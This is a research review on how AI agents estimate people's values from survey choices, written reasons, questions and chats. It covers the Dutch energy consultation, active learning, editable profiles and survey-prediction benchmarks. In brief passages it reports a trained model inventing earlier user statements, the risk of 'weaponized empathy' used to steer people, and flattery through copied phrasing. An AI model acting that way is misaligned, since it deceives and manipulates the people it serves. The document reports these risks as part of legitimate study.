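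Siebert and Liscio's teams also combine the methods, applying MO, then MC, then TB. The next table shows the scores for the resident who gives these two reasons.

| Method | Cost | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (points) | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| M (mentions) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MO | 100 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Combination | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 40 |

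On its own, MO puts the only two values the resident mentioned at the bottom of the ranking, because it takes points away from them and leaves the others unchanged. MC corrects this by lowering the values the resident didn't mention. The final ranking puts leadership and self-determination first, as method M does, and orders the other three by points. For the 500 participants who gave no written motivation, more than a third of the total, the combination gives the same ranking as the points alone.

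The combination reduced the number of ones in the matrix from 21 to an average of 15.7 across all participants. Liscio and colleagues warn that this reduction could become a problem if the starting matrix had fewer ones, or if an agent used the method repeatedly over several consultations.

### Comparing the estimates with two judges

The two judges already knew about values and about this survey, but the researchers didn't tell them how the methods worked. For up to four pairs of values per participant, the judges said which value the participant put first, that the two were equal, or that they didn't know.

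The judges made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them, or 27%. In 269 comparisons both judges gave some other answer, and they agreed on 122 of these, or 45%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.247. By a common convention this is "fair" agreement, but it is low for judgments used as ground truth.

The kappa implies that the judges would have agreed 27% of the time by chance. If they had used the three answers in the same proportions, they would have agreed by chance at least a third of the time, so their proportions must have differed. For example, one judge may have called two values equal more often than the other did.

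Liscio and colleagues based their main comparison on the 122 answers the judges agreed on. The table shows how often each method gave the same answer as the judges.

| Method | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Where both judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (points) | 23% | 29% | 27% |
| M (mentions) | 60% | 51% | 69% |
| TB | 39% | 37% | 44% |
| MC | 55% | 45% | 60% |
| MO | 21% | 28% | 22% |
| Combination | 63% | 51% | 71% |

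The combination matched 87 of the 122 answers and the points alone matched 33, a ratio that Liscio and colleagues report as 2.64. Siebert and colleagues had reported a ratio of 3.31 in 2022. The corrected entry in the matrix may explain at least some of the difference.

Both ratios make the improvement look larger than it is, because the points alone are a weak baseline. Choosing at random among the three possible answers would match the judges a third of the time, slightly more often than method C did. Breaking ties was enough to raise matches from 33 to 54, which suggests that many of method C's failures were ties. That is plausible given how many points went to policies 1 and 2.

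Counting mentions in the written reasons alone matched 84 of the 122 answers, only three fewer than combining the reasons with the choices. Liscio and colleagues say that they need other data to confirm that combining the two sources helps. They also tried applying MC before MO and chose the order that gave better results, which could easily account for a lead of three answers.

The choice of method would matter to a council that used the results. Leadership had the lowest average rank of the five values when only the points were used, and the highest when only the reasons were used. Combining the two put cost-effectiveness and nature at the top, with no significant difference between them, and leadership in the lower group with self-determination and cooperation.

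### What agreement with the judges can show

The judges read the same motivations that the methods used. If a resident wrote about self-determination and didn't mention cost, a judge would naturally put self-determination first, and so would a method that counts mentions. The evaluation therefore shows that these methods can reproduce an informed reader's interpretation of the survey, but not that the reader is right about residents' values. Reproducing that interpretation is still useful, because no one has time to read thousands of comments and rank each writer's values by hand.

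A resident might oppose a wind farm because it might lower the price of their house, but write about protecting the landscape. Both judges would probably rank nature as the resident's top value, and the estimate that combines choices with written reasons would probably do the same. The evaluation would count this as a success, so it can't be used to answer the objection that people invent reasons after choosing.

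The researchers also selected test cases in a way that favoured large differences, picking pairs of values at random from rankings on which the methods disagreed. This is efficient when judges' time is limited, but it leaves out cases where all the methods agree. Suppose the methods agreed on half of all pairs, and the judges accepted 80% of those answers. Overall, the combination would then match about 76% of the judges' answers and the points alone about 54%, so the ratio would fall from 2.64 to 1.4.

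Using only the answers on which the judges agreed probably also made the test easier, since the text was likely clearest in those cases. The combination matched 71% of these answers, but only 63% of all the first judge's answers and 51% of all the second's. The margin of error on the 71% is about eight points, and probably larger because several comparisons could come from the same participant.

Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were correct. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that using outside judges limits the validity of their results, and say the most effective remedy would be to consult the participants. They designed the methods for use during a consultation, when this would be possible, but tested them on one that had already ended.

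They also point out that the readers labelled a value only when it supported the writer's choice. People sometimes mention a value because their choice harms it, as when someone accepts damage to the landscape in return for cheaper energy. Such a comment is unusually good evidence about the person's priorities, because the person names both sides of the trade-off and says which one they chose. Labelling only the supporting values loses this information.

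### Readers who find different values in the same text

All of the methods depend on the labels, including method C, whose matrix the researchers built from them. Four readers had settled on the list of values together, so it is unclear how differently people would label the same text if they worked alone.

Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, asked five people to label 50 motivations from the same survey using a longer list of 54 values, based on Schwartz's theory, which the researchers then grouped into 20. Agreement on the values was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two readers) of 0.014. The five readers agreed much better on the topic of each text, with a kappa of 0.51, so they seem to have understood what the residents were writing about.

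The study is small, and 20 overlapping categories give readers many ways to disagree. Agreement might well be higher with the five values from the original analysis, which are closer to the language of the survey. The result can't be compared directly with the judges' kappa of 0.247, because the judges were ranking two values for a person rather than finding values in a text. Still, the result gives little reason to treat any one reader's labels as correct.

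Some of the disagreement may follow a pattern. Dobrinoiu and colleagues asked a small language model to predict which values each reader would find in a text. They scored it with the F1 measure, which is 1 if the model predicts all of the reader's labels and no others. The average score was 0.22 when the model had no information about the reader, and 0.35 when it had that reader's labels for the sentiment, emotions, arguments and topic of the text and of nine similar ones. Giving it examples of only one of these kinds of label did not improve the average over the five readers.

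This extra information would not have helped if the readers had labelled values at random. But part of the gain may come from information in the labels about the text rather than about the reader. At a score of 0.35, the model also still got most of the labels wrong. A stronger model would probably predict each reader better, but the readers would still disagree with each other.

Disagreement over a single label can change a person's whole ranking. Suppose the resident from the earlier example explains the 40 points for policy 2 by writing that neighbours should arrange their own energy together. If one reader labels this self-determination, MC ranks self-determination first, followed by cost-effectiveness and nature, with leadership and cooperation tied for last.

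Another reader labels the same sentence as cooperation. MC now lowers only cost-effectiveness and nature, the two values that ranked above cooperation. Cooperation and leadership tie for first with 80 points each, followed by self-determination with 70, cost-effectiveness with 60 and nature with 50. Leadership has moved from joint last to joint first, although neither reader found it in the text. In the hybrid setting that Liscio and colleagues propose, the agent would ask the resident which label was right.

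## Tests of whom and what to ask next

An agent can't put every question to every resident, because people tire of answering, and Liscio and colleagues note that the extra effort may discourage some from taking part. Active learning means choosing the next question based on what the agent would learn from the answer. The agent has to choose whom to ask when there are many participants, and what to ask when there is only one.

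### Choosing a question for its answer

Suppose an agent thinks a driver's weight on efficiency is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability, and knows that β is 10. It can ask about a trip where the routes are almost identical, or about one where the faster route scores half a point higher on efficiency and half a point lower on sustainability.

The agent can't predict either answer better than a coin toss, but only the second question is worth asking. On that trip, a driver with a weight of 0.7 takes the faster route 88% of the time, and a driver with a weight of 0.3 takes it 12% of the time. On the first trip, both drivers choose more or less at random. Information gain measures the difference:

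gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

H is unpredictability in bits, which is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is to the agent, and the second is how unpredictable it would be to someone who knew the driver's weights. The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first trip and 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits for the second. A cruder rule, uncertainty sampling, uses only the first term, so it would rate the two questions equally.

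Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, describe the usual procedure for choosing questions. For each question not yet asked, the agent estimates how likely each answer is and how uncertain it would be after receiving that answer. It asks the question that would leave the least uncertainty on average, updates its beliefs, and repeats. Finding the best sequence of questions generally takes too much computation, so most methods look only one question ahead.

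### Asking people whose points and reasons disagree

Liscio and colleagues use a disambiguation strategy to choose whom to ask. In their plan for the Dutch energy survey, a text classifier predicts which of the five values each motivation mentions. The agent then ranks each person's values twice, once from the points alone and once from the predicted mentions alone. It first asks the people whose two rankings differ most whether it has read their text correctly. The classifier learns from their corrections, so the estimates should improve for everyone else too.

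The agent measures the gap between two rankings R and S by their Kemeny distance:

d(R, S) = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ |rⱼₖ − sⱼₖ|

Here rⱼₖ is 1 if R ranks value j above value k, −1 if it ranks j below k, and 0 if they are tied, and sⱼₖ is the same for S. The sum counts every pair of values twice, and the ½ corrects for that. A pair therefore adds 2 if the rankings order it in opposite ways, 1 if it is tied in only one of them, and 0 if they agree.

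Suppose a resident's points rank cost-effectiveness first, nature second and self-determination third, but the resident's text mentions only self-determination. A ranking based on the text alone then puts self-determination first and leaves the other two tied.

- **Cost-effectiveness and nature:** ordered by the points, tied in the text, so 1.
- **Cost-effectiveness and self-determination:** opposite orders, so 2.
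- **Nature and self-determination:** opposite orders, so 2.

The distance is 5, out of a maximum of 6 for three values. If the text had mentioned none of the three values, every pair would be tied and the distance would be 3.

### A replay of stored labels

Liscio and colleagues tested the strategy using existing labels instead of asking residents. Whenever the strategy selected a resident, the program looked up the labels that human readers had given that resident's motivations and treated them as the resident's answer. The test therefore assumes that the residents would have agreed with the readers.

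The classifier, a Dutch language model called RobBERT, reached a micro F1 of 0.64 when trained on all the available motivations. Micro F1 pools the labels for all the values before calculating the score, so common values count for more. Two English models scored 0.65 on translated text.

The researchers divided the data into ten parts and held back a different part in each test. They first trained the classifier on the motivations of 10% of the available participants, then added 39 people, or 5%, at each step. They compared the strategy with picking 39 people at random and with uncertainty sampling, which picked the 145 motivations whose predicted labels were least certain, regardless of who wrote them.

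After each step they measured the classifier's F1 on the held-back motivations and how far the held-back participants' rankings were from those a fully trained classifier would have produced. The fully trained classifier's rankings were themselves imperfect, on average 1.88 away from rankings based on the readers' labels, or nearly one reversed pair per person.

No strategy was clearly best. All three came close to the full F1 once the classifier had about 30% of the motivations. At around 15%, uncertainty sampling gave slightly worse rankings than the other two, but the difference was too small to support a conclusion. Picking people at random worked about as well as picking the most inconsistent ones.

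### Why the largest gaps taught so little

The strategy tended to select people who had written less than average. Someone who mentions one value, or none, gets a text-based ranking that is mostly ties, and a tie counts towards the distance even though it contradicts nothing. The table shows this for the resident from the last section, whose points rank cost-effectiveness first, nature second, leadership and cooperation joint third, and self-determination last.

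| Values mentioned in the text | Pairs in opposite order | Pairs tied in only one ranking | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Cost-effectiveness once | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Nature twice, cost-effectiveness once | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Self-determination once | 4 | 5 | 13 |

The resident in the third row has the smallest distance, even though they contradict their own points about which value comes first. The resident in the first row has more than twice that distance without any contradiction, so the agent would approach this resident much sooner. Doing so would only confirm that a text contained none of the five values.

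Five values make ten pairs, so the distance between two rankings can reach 20, and a ranking without ties is always 10 away from one in which everything is tied. The average distance in the survey was 8.0, with a standard deviation of 3.5. People mentioned the five values so rarely that missing text could produce a distance of that size with little real conflict. The value-option matrix also puts cost-effectiveness first or joint first for everyone, so residents who write about something else will usually seem to disagree with their own points.

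Liscio and colleagues accept that the distance may be a poor guide to whom to ask. They also point out that the rankings depend mainly on how accurate the classifier is, and that it improved at about the same rate under all three strategies. They suggest selecting people whose points are most unlike the average, or whose estimated rankings have the most ties. Another simple change would be to count only pairs in opposite order, which would put the first resident in the table last in the queue.

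The comparison may overstate the strategy's performance, because the researchers plotted progress against the number of motivations labelled, and the people the strategy selected supplied fewer motivations each. The strategy would probably have looked slightly worse than random selection if they had plotted progress against the number of people contacted.

The test was also too narrow, because it measured improvement only for held-back participants, whom the agent never contacts. The people who take part in a conversation may gain the most from it, since they can correct a misreading or reconsider a choice. A replay of stored labels can't measure that benefit.

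### When one person's answers shift

For a single person, active learning has a better record, at least with simulated people. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. Each patient had between 3 and 15 features, such as years on the waiting list or number of dependents. Each simulated person had a random weight between −1 and 1 for every feature and answered between 5 and 50 comparisons. The researchers checked how many of 1,000 new comparisons the estimated weights predicted correctly and how far those weights were from the true ones, averaging the results over 50 such people.

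Keswani and colleagues compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. One chooses a question about the two patients whose scores are closest under the current estimate. The other, a Bayesian method, chooses the question with the highest information gain. When the simulated people had fixed additive weights and never erred, both methods beat random questions in every setting. They then broke these assumptions one at a time.

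Some simulated people changed their weights after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. For example, some began to consider only their most important feature, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered. When people narrowed to their most important feature after 10 comparisons, the Bayesian method overtook random questions again within another 10. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the test. They had chosen their earlier questions to estimate the person's old weights.

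The estimator always assumed a weighted sum, but some simulated people followed if-then rules instead, such as giving priority to anyone over 50. With few features, active learning then did about as well as random questions or worse, and with many features the Bayesian method was only marginally better. Other simulated people gave dependents more weight when the patient was young, or used facts that weren't available to the estimator. Active learning kept its advantage with a few such departures, but the advantage shrank as their number grew.

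The effect of noise in people's answers depended on its source. If people computed each patient's worth correctly and then made a random error of a fixed typical size, the Bayesian method kept its lead even when the errors were large. The other active method lost its lead, probably because it asks about close calls, where such errors are most likely to change the answer. If the weights themselves fluctuated from one question to the next, neither method beat random questions at almost any level of noise. One likely reason is that fluctuating weights cause larger errors when the patients differ more, so the agent can't avoid the noise by choosing patients who differ more.

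Keswani and colleagues think designers could handle many of these problems if they knew about them in advance, for example by giving older answers less influence. They also suggest using a fixed list of questions that proved informative with earlier people as a tougher baseline than random questions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) investigated whether real people resemble the stable or the unstable simulations by repeating six kidney comparisons with 1,227 people over up to five sessions.

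### Language models that choose the questions

A language model might be good at choosing questions because it has a great deal of information about what people tend to care about. The most informative comparison of methods for choosing questions is in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026). The simulated users wanted answers to medical, mathematical, social or common-sense problems, and differed in how they wanted the answers explained, for example formally or with humour. Users cared about two to four criteria on average, and each method could ask five questions. GPT-4.1 then wrote an answer based on the inferred preferences and scored how well it suited the user.

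In the table, an answer written with no knowledge of the user scores 0 and one written with full knowledge scores 100.

| Method | Medical | Mathematical | Social | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, prompted to ask good questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| The same model, trained on the final scores | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| Small Bayesian model | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

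The Bayesian model had about 12,000 parameters, while the language model had 8 billion. The Bayesian model learned beforehand which preferences go together, so when a user rejected a conversational tone, it could predict that the user wanted formal definitions and ask about those next. The trained language model tended to ask everyone the same questions. On the mathematical problems, it never changed its next question in response to an answer.

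Most of the Bayesian model's score came from knowing the population's preferences. Predicting from average preferences, without asking any questions, beat the trained language model in three of the four subjects, and asking five questions added only four to six points. Choosing the questions well mattered even less. Five well-chosen questions closed 24% of the remaining gap, compared with 21% for five random ones, which saves about one question.

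These results are a poor guide to what current language models can do. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, and the prompted version had no data about the population. The users were also simulated and gave minimal answers. When Bose and colleagues made them more talkative, the trained model learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) also replayed recorded answers, but they came from real people. A program chose which questions to ask 848 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey, from 131 that each had already answered. The program represents a person by 32 numbers learned from other respondents, and picks the question expected to reveal most about that person's other answers. It stopped after about eight questions on average, by which point it had achieved 94% of the improvement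 in prediction that the person's full set of answers would have given. A standard adaptive test, which places everyone on a single scale, achieved 42% at best.

The gap between 94% and 42% corresponds to only 1.65 percentage points of accuracy, which implies that even the full set of answers improved predictions by only about three points. The 32 numbers are also not value weights. Xu and colleagues add that survey answers are only modestly related to behaviour.

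They also had a language model choose questions from a shortlist of 15. In a test with simulated diners who differed in their taste for spicy and vegetarian food, the model achieved 26% of the possible improvement in accuracy, compared with 85% for their own program. They attribute such gaps to the choice of questions, because all the systems predict equally well before asking anything. But each system also interprets the answers differently, so some of their program's lead may come from using the answers better.

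Wang and colleagues use a language model to predict how each of a set of imaginary people would answer every question. The agent then treats a new user as one of these people, raises the probability of those whose predicted answers match the user's, and chooses questions by the look-ahead procedure rather than having the language model choose them. This works without data from earlier users, but it depends on the imaginary people including someone like the new user.

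Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the language model more narrowly, to judge which features are irrelevant to a robot's task. The robot works out from a person's demonstrations which of the other features the person taught poorly, then asks the person to compare movements that differ in those features. In simulation, starting from this diagnosis improved results by up to 30.8% over standard active learning when questions were few. It also helped the robot recover the weights in a study with live participants, whom the researchers had told what to aim for.

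The robot in that study also told people which features to concentrate on, and this improved the estimates further. This guidance suits a task in which the right weights are fixed and people overlook some features, but it is riskier when the weights are the person's own. A driver told to concentrate on fuel may give it more weight than usual or ignore time altogether. If the driver ignores time, the answer shows that the driver prefers to burn less fuel, but not how many minutes the driver would give up to do so.

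## Experiments that check estimates against people's own answers

Outside judges ranked the Dutch residents' values, but nobody asked the residents whether the rankings were right. Other researchers have checked estimates against people's own answers in three ways. Some tested the estimates on choices that hadn't been used to produce them, some compared them with a questionnaire the person had filled in, and some predicted a person's survey answers from earlier ones. Several also asked people what they thought of the results, and people sometimes preferred estimates that predicted their choices no better than the alternatives.

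### Ten named dimensions

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran the same experiment with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 people choosing films. Each person made 20 choices between two options. The researchers had a language model work out ten things people were likely to care about, so that they didn't have to estimate 4,096 weights per person.

For each of 100 pairs of options, the language model wrote five reasons for choosing each option. It grouped the reasons into themes and condensed the themes into dimensions, each with a name and two ends. The ten dimensions for dilemmas include moral integrity, social harmony, adherence to tradition and privacy, which are values or close to values. The ten dimensions for films, which include humour, action and emotional depth, are matters of taste.

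The model then compared many pairs of options on each dimension, for example by picking the funnier of two films, and the researchers turned these comparisons into scores. Finally, they looked for a way to compute each score from the 4,096 numbers that describe an option. This gives each dimension a list of 4,096 multipliers, called a direction. Projecting a choice onto a direction means multiplying each difference between the two options' numbers by its multiplier and adding up the results.

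After projection, ten numbers describe a choice. A comedy might score 0.6 higher than a thriller on humour and 0.4 lower on action. The additive and logistic formulas then work as they did for the driver, with ten weights per person.

The researchers fitted a person's weights to 19 of 20 choices, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for all 20. Predictions using the named dimensions were correct more often than those using ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films, or about one and a half more choices out of 20.

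Random directions are a weak baseline because they may not correspond to anything a person cares about. A stronger baseline is the ten directions along which the options vary most, which a standard statistical method can find without a language model. The named dimensions predicted better than those ten directions for dilemmas and about equally well for films. For films, then, the main benefit of the names is that people can read them and object.

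### Letting people correct the inferences

About a third of the participants only made choices. After each choice, the rest also saw three statements about what it suggested, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group of these participants could keep or remove each statement, and the other could change its strength on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

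This can resolve ambiguity in a person's choice. Someone who picks the comedy over the thriller may want to laugh or may want to avoid car chases. If they keep the statement about humour and remove the one about action, the program can identify humour as the reason.

The program averages a person's responses to the statements into a second set of weights, θ̄. It then looks for the weights θ that minimise

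misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The misfit is small when the weights make the person's choices likely. The second term keeps a few choices from producing very large weights. The third pulls the weights towards the person's edits, with strength set by μ.

The table shows accuracy gains, in percentage points, over a model that used the same ten dimensions without the edits. The first column uses settings that the researchers tuned on some participants and tested on others. The second uses the settings that produced the profiles participants saw. The last column shows how much participants preferred the edited profile to the unedited one, where zero means no preference. An asterisk marks gains that the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

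| Task and type of edit | Accuracy gain, tuned settings | Accuracy gain, settings participants saw | Preference for edited profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +1.1* | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7* | +0.1* | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +0.5* | +1.37 |

The edits helped most when the program had observed only a few choices, and helped less as it observed more. Asking is therefore most useful when an agent has just started observing someone.

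The way the program chose its statements may have limited the gains. It suggested a stronger statement when the two options differed more on a dimension, so picking a very funny film over a grim one produced "You love humour", though even a mild liking for humour would be enough for that choice. People who could only keep or remove a statement couldn't tone it down. That might explain why their edits didn't help with films, but not why the same kind of edit worked better than the five levels for dilemmas.

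The researchers also simulated participants who cared about two or three dimensions, knew which ones, and made a mistake on one statement in ten. With the settings that real participants saw, the simulated edits raised accuracy on dilemmas by 3.7 points in the keep-or-remove format and 5.7 points in the five-level format, compared with 1.8 and 1.1 points for real people's edits. Real people's edits seem to contain less information about their choices than edits based on accurate self-knowledge would. The comparison is rough because each simulated group had only 50 people and real people may care about more than three dimensions.

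Even without edits, the named dimensions predicted only 56% to 65% of the simulated people's choices, although these people followed the assumed choice model exactly. Twenty noisy choices are too few to estimate ten weights accurately.

### Profiles that people preferred but that predicted no better

The preferences in the table are almost the reverse of the accuracy gains. Participants liked the edited film profiles about twice as much as the edited dilemma profiles, yet the film profiles they saw predicted their choices no better than the unedited ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues think people find it easier to put their taste in films into words.

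One explanation is that people recognised their own corrections. Someone who has just told the program several times that they love humour will probably like a profile that puts humour first. Their approval would then show that the program had recorded the edits, not that the edits were right.

But the edited profiles may also have been more accurate in a way the test did not detect. In the Roadworld simulations, quite different weights could produce nearly the same choices, so a profile can describe a person more accurately without predicting their choices any better. The researchers also asked participants which film they would rather watch "right now". A person who loves serious drama may want something light that evening, and a profile of their general taste would then predict the choice badly.

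Participants' ratings gave some direct evidence for this second view. They rated one prediction from each model, on pairs of options the researchers picked because the models tended to disagree about them. They rated the edited model's prediction higher for films as well as dilemmas. But one prediction per model is very little evidence, and the rating is again the person's own judgment.

Testing the profiles on choices made weeks later, between films that posed new trade-offs, would help separate these explanations. If the edited profile still predicted no better, it would be hard to argue that it was closer to the person's weights. For now, when a person says a profile describes them, an agent shouldn't take that as proof that it can predict what they will choose.

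### Estimating values from a month of conversation

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people to chat for about a month with "Day", a chatbot built on the language model Claude Sonnet 4. The chatbot's instructions described a casual conversation with a good friend and didn't mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages about work, food, games and their worries.

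The participants also filled in a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, with three items for each of 19 values. Each item describes a person, for example someone who thinks it important to be wealthy, and participants rate their similarity to that person from 1 to 6. A language model then answered the same items on each participant's behalf, using only the chats, and generated reasons for its answers.

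The model matched the participant's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guesses would match evenly spread answers 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

These figures overstate how well the estimates captured differences between people. If nearly everyone says thinking for themselves matters, a model can score well by giving everyone a high mark. A better test is whether the model gives higher marks to the people who gave themselves higher marks. The table therefore includes weighted kappa, which is like the kappa used in the Dutch survey but penalises large errors more than small ones. Zero again means agreement no better than chance.

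| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 29% | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46% | 79% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 19% | 54% | 0.15 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 19% | 51% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction of thought | 38% | 75% | 0.01 |

For self-direction of thought, the model's estimates were within one point of participants' own answers three-quarters of the time, but they barely distinguished one participant from another. The estimates for humility were within one point less often, but distinguished between participants better than those for any other value. The average kappa across all 19 values was about 0.25.

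The questionnaire is also an imperfect standard. Participants' answers to the three items on self-direction of thought had an internal consistency of only 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement. Even a perfect estimate would have scored low against answers this unreliable. One participant admitted misreading some questions, and another thought that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale.

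### Errors that follow a pattern

The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition and power. Yun and colleagues think it probably picked up this bias from its training data. If so, longer conversations might not remove it, and an agent would give too little weight to tradition for the people who care about it most.

The model also took a participant's silence on a topic as evidence that they cared little about it. One participant had never discussed national security with the chatbot, so the model rated the importance of a stable country at 2 out of 6 for them, though they had rated it at 5. Another participant had rated wealth at 5, but the model rated it at 2, partly because the participant had mentioned a cheap kebab.

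In a third kind of error, the model confused similar motives, correctly identifying a feeling but linking it to the wrong value. One participant had written that she felt embarrassed to exist, and the model rated the importance of avoiding shame to her as 6 out of 6. She had answered 3, and explained that she didn't really care what other people thought of her.

Because the participants were all in their twenties and came from the researchers' own networks, these error rates may not apply to other groups. The examples still show why an agent should distinguish "this person doesn't care" from "this never came up". In the second case, it should remain highly uncertain and could ask the person.

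### Explanations that change the person's answer

Yun and colleagues showed participants two charts of their values without saying which came from the questionnaire and which the model had made from the chats. Fifteen of the 20 thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better, and five chose the model's.

They also had a language model answer questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, in each participant's voice. The model based its answers on the chats, the questionnaire scores, random values, or the opposite of the participant's apparent values. Participants rated the answers without knowing which of these each answer was based on.

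| What the answer was based on | How much it sounded "like me" (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Chats | 77 |
| Questionnaire scores | 73 |
| Random values | 51 |
| Opposite values | 35 |

Answers based on random values scored more than half the maximum, partly because some were bland enough to suit almost anyone. The ratings also didn't separate agreement from style. Some participants said an answer expressed what they believed but they would never have put it that way. The reverse can also happen, so an agent that copies someone's phrasing could win approval for opinions the person doesn't hold.

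At the end of the study, 13 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and seven agreed that it can have them. The 13 were giving a general opinion about AI, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model had estimated their own values correctly. Most participants had just chosen the questionnaire's chart over the model's.

Some participants changed their minds about their own values after reading the model's reasons. The participant who had rated national stability at 5 read the model's explanation that he didn't think about it, and said, "Wait, this one is really true." He may have realised that his first answer was careless. Or he may have been persuaded by a fluent explanation that he lacks a value he actually holds, since the model's only evidence was that the subject never came up.

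Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of a person to steer them or extract information. A system could describe someone's values perfectly and still act against their interests. They recommend explanations that give reasons for and against the conclusion, show how uncertain the system is, and link to the messages it relied on. They also suggest asking the person for their own view first.

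Participants completed the questionnaire before they saw any estimates, so the estimates could not have influenced the answers used to measure agreement. If an agent explains its estimate before asking whether it is right, the agent can't tell how much of the person's agreement the explanation caused.

### Predicting answers to a survey

Survey data allow tests on far more people. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned answers to the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". They gave language models up to 200 of a person's statements and asked the models to pick the statement that the same person had chosen on other questions. The test covered 800 people and 13 topics.

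The table shows the share of answers that each method predicted correctly. In the coarse version, the options differ only in general direction. In the fine version, they also differ in degree, such as feeling "very secure" or "quite secure".

| Method | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographic facts only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
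| Most common answer in the survey | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Small language model trained on the survey | 74.7% | 60.6% |

GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gained almost nine points on the coarse version from reading 200 statements, but it still did slightly worse than always predicting the most popular answer. On the fine version, the statements helped it less than a few demographic facts did.

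The simple rules have an advantage in this comparison because they use other respondents' answers, which GPT-4o did not have. But an agent could often get such data. The model trained on them had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and beat the most popular answer by about ten points on the coarse version and 12 on the fine one. The statements therefore contained a good deal of information about the individual that GPT-4o had failed to use.

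### What newer models achieve

Newer models have made less difference than one might expect. In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 480 respondents to the same survey. They hid all of a person's answers on one topic and had the model predict them from the person's answers on the other topics. The model was 52.1% accurate when given a list of statements like Jiang and colleagues', and 57.4% accurate when given profiles that a language model had written from the same answers, in the role of experts on each topic.

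These scores aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 63.5%. Hiding a whole topic makes the task harder, but the scoring was more lenient because it accepted answers in roughly the right range. The same paper reports 90.8% accuracy when the profile covered every topic, but in that test the model was mostly repeating answers it had already been given.

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a Dutch panel that questions the same people year after year. They gave models a person's answers from before 2023 and had them predict that person's 2023 answers to regular questions on subjects such as health, work, politics and religion. GPT-5.4 predicted 47.8% of answers exactly with no information about the person, 50.7% with background facts such as age and income, and 53.1% with a summary of past answers plus the most relevant ones.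 The best result, from Gemini 3 Flash, was 53.6%.

Stronger models have come out since, but a better model may not help much if the past answers contain too little information. Jia and colleagues found that accuracy depended less on the model than on the kind of question and the kind of person. Predictions were best for questions that most people answer alike and for people with common patterns of answers. An agent would thus do worst for people with unusual patterns of answers, whose views are the riskiest to guess.

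*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires. With the partial exception of GPT-4, models often had a low average error because their estimates stayed close to the population average, not because they had captured the individual.

The way an agent presents a person's history to a model also affects how accurately the model predicts that person's answers. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4-nano predicted 57.3% of people's answers to questions about product prices from their full survey transcripts. A summary designed for the task raised this to 62.3%.

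Raw accuracy is partly misleading because people don't always repeat their own answers. Some researchers therefore divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people give the same answers when asked again. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), models given more than 500 answers per person correctly predicted 71.7% of held-out answers in the Twin-2K-500 dataset. That is 87.7% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, which implies that they repeated about 82% of them.

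Park and colleagues used interviews as well as surveys to build simulated versions of 1,052 Americans. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports their results on the same relative scale. The simulations scored 0.86 on a general social survey, but using demographic facts alone gave 0.74, so most of the score didn't depend on knowing the individual. On economic games, where people decide how to divide or risk money, the simulations scored only 0.66. Those games are closer than opinion questions to the decisions an agent would make for someone.

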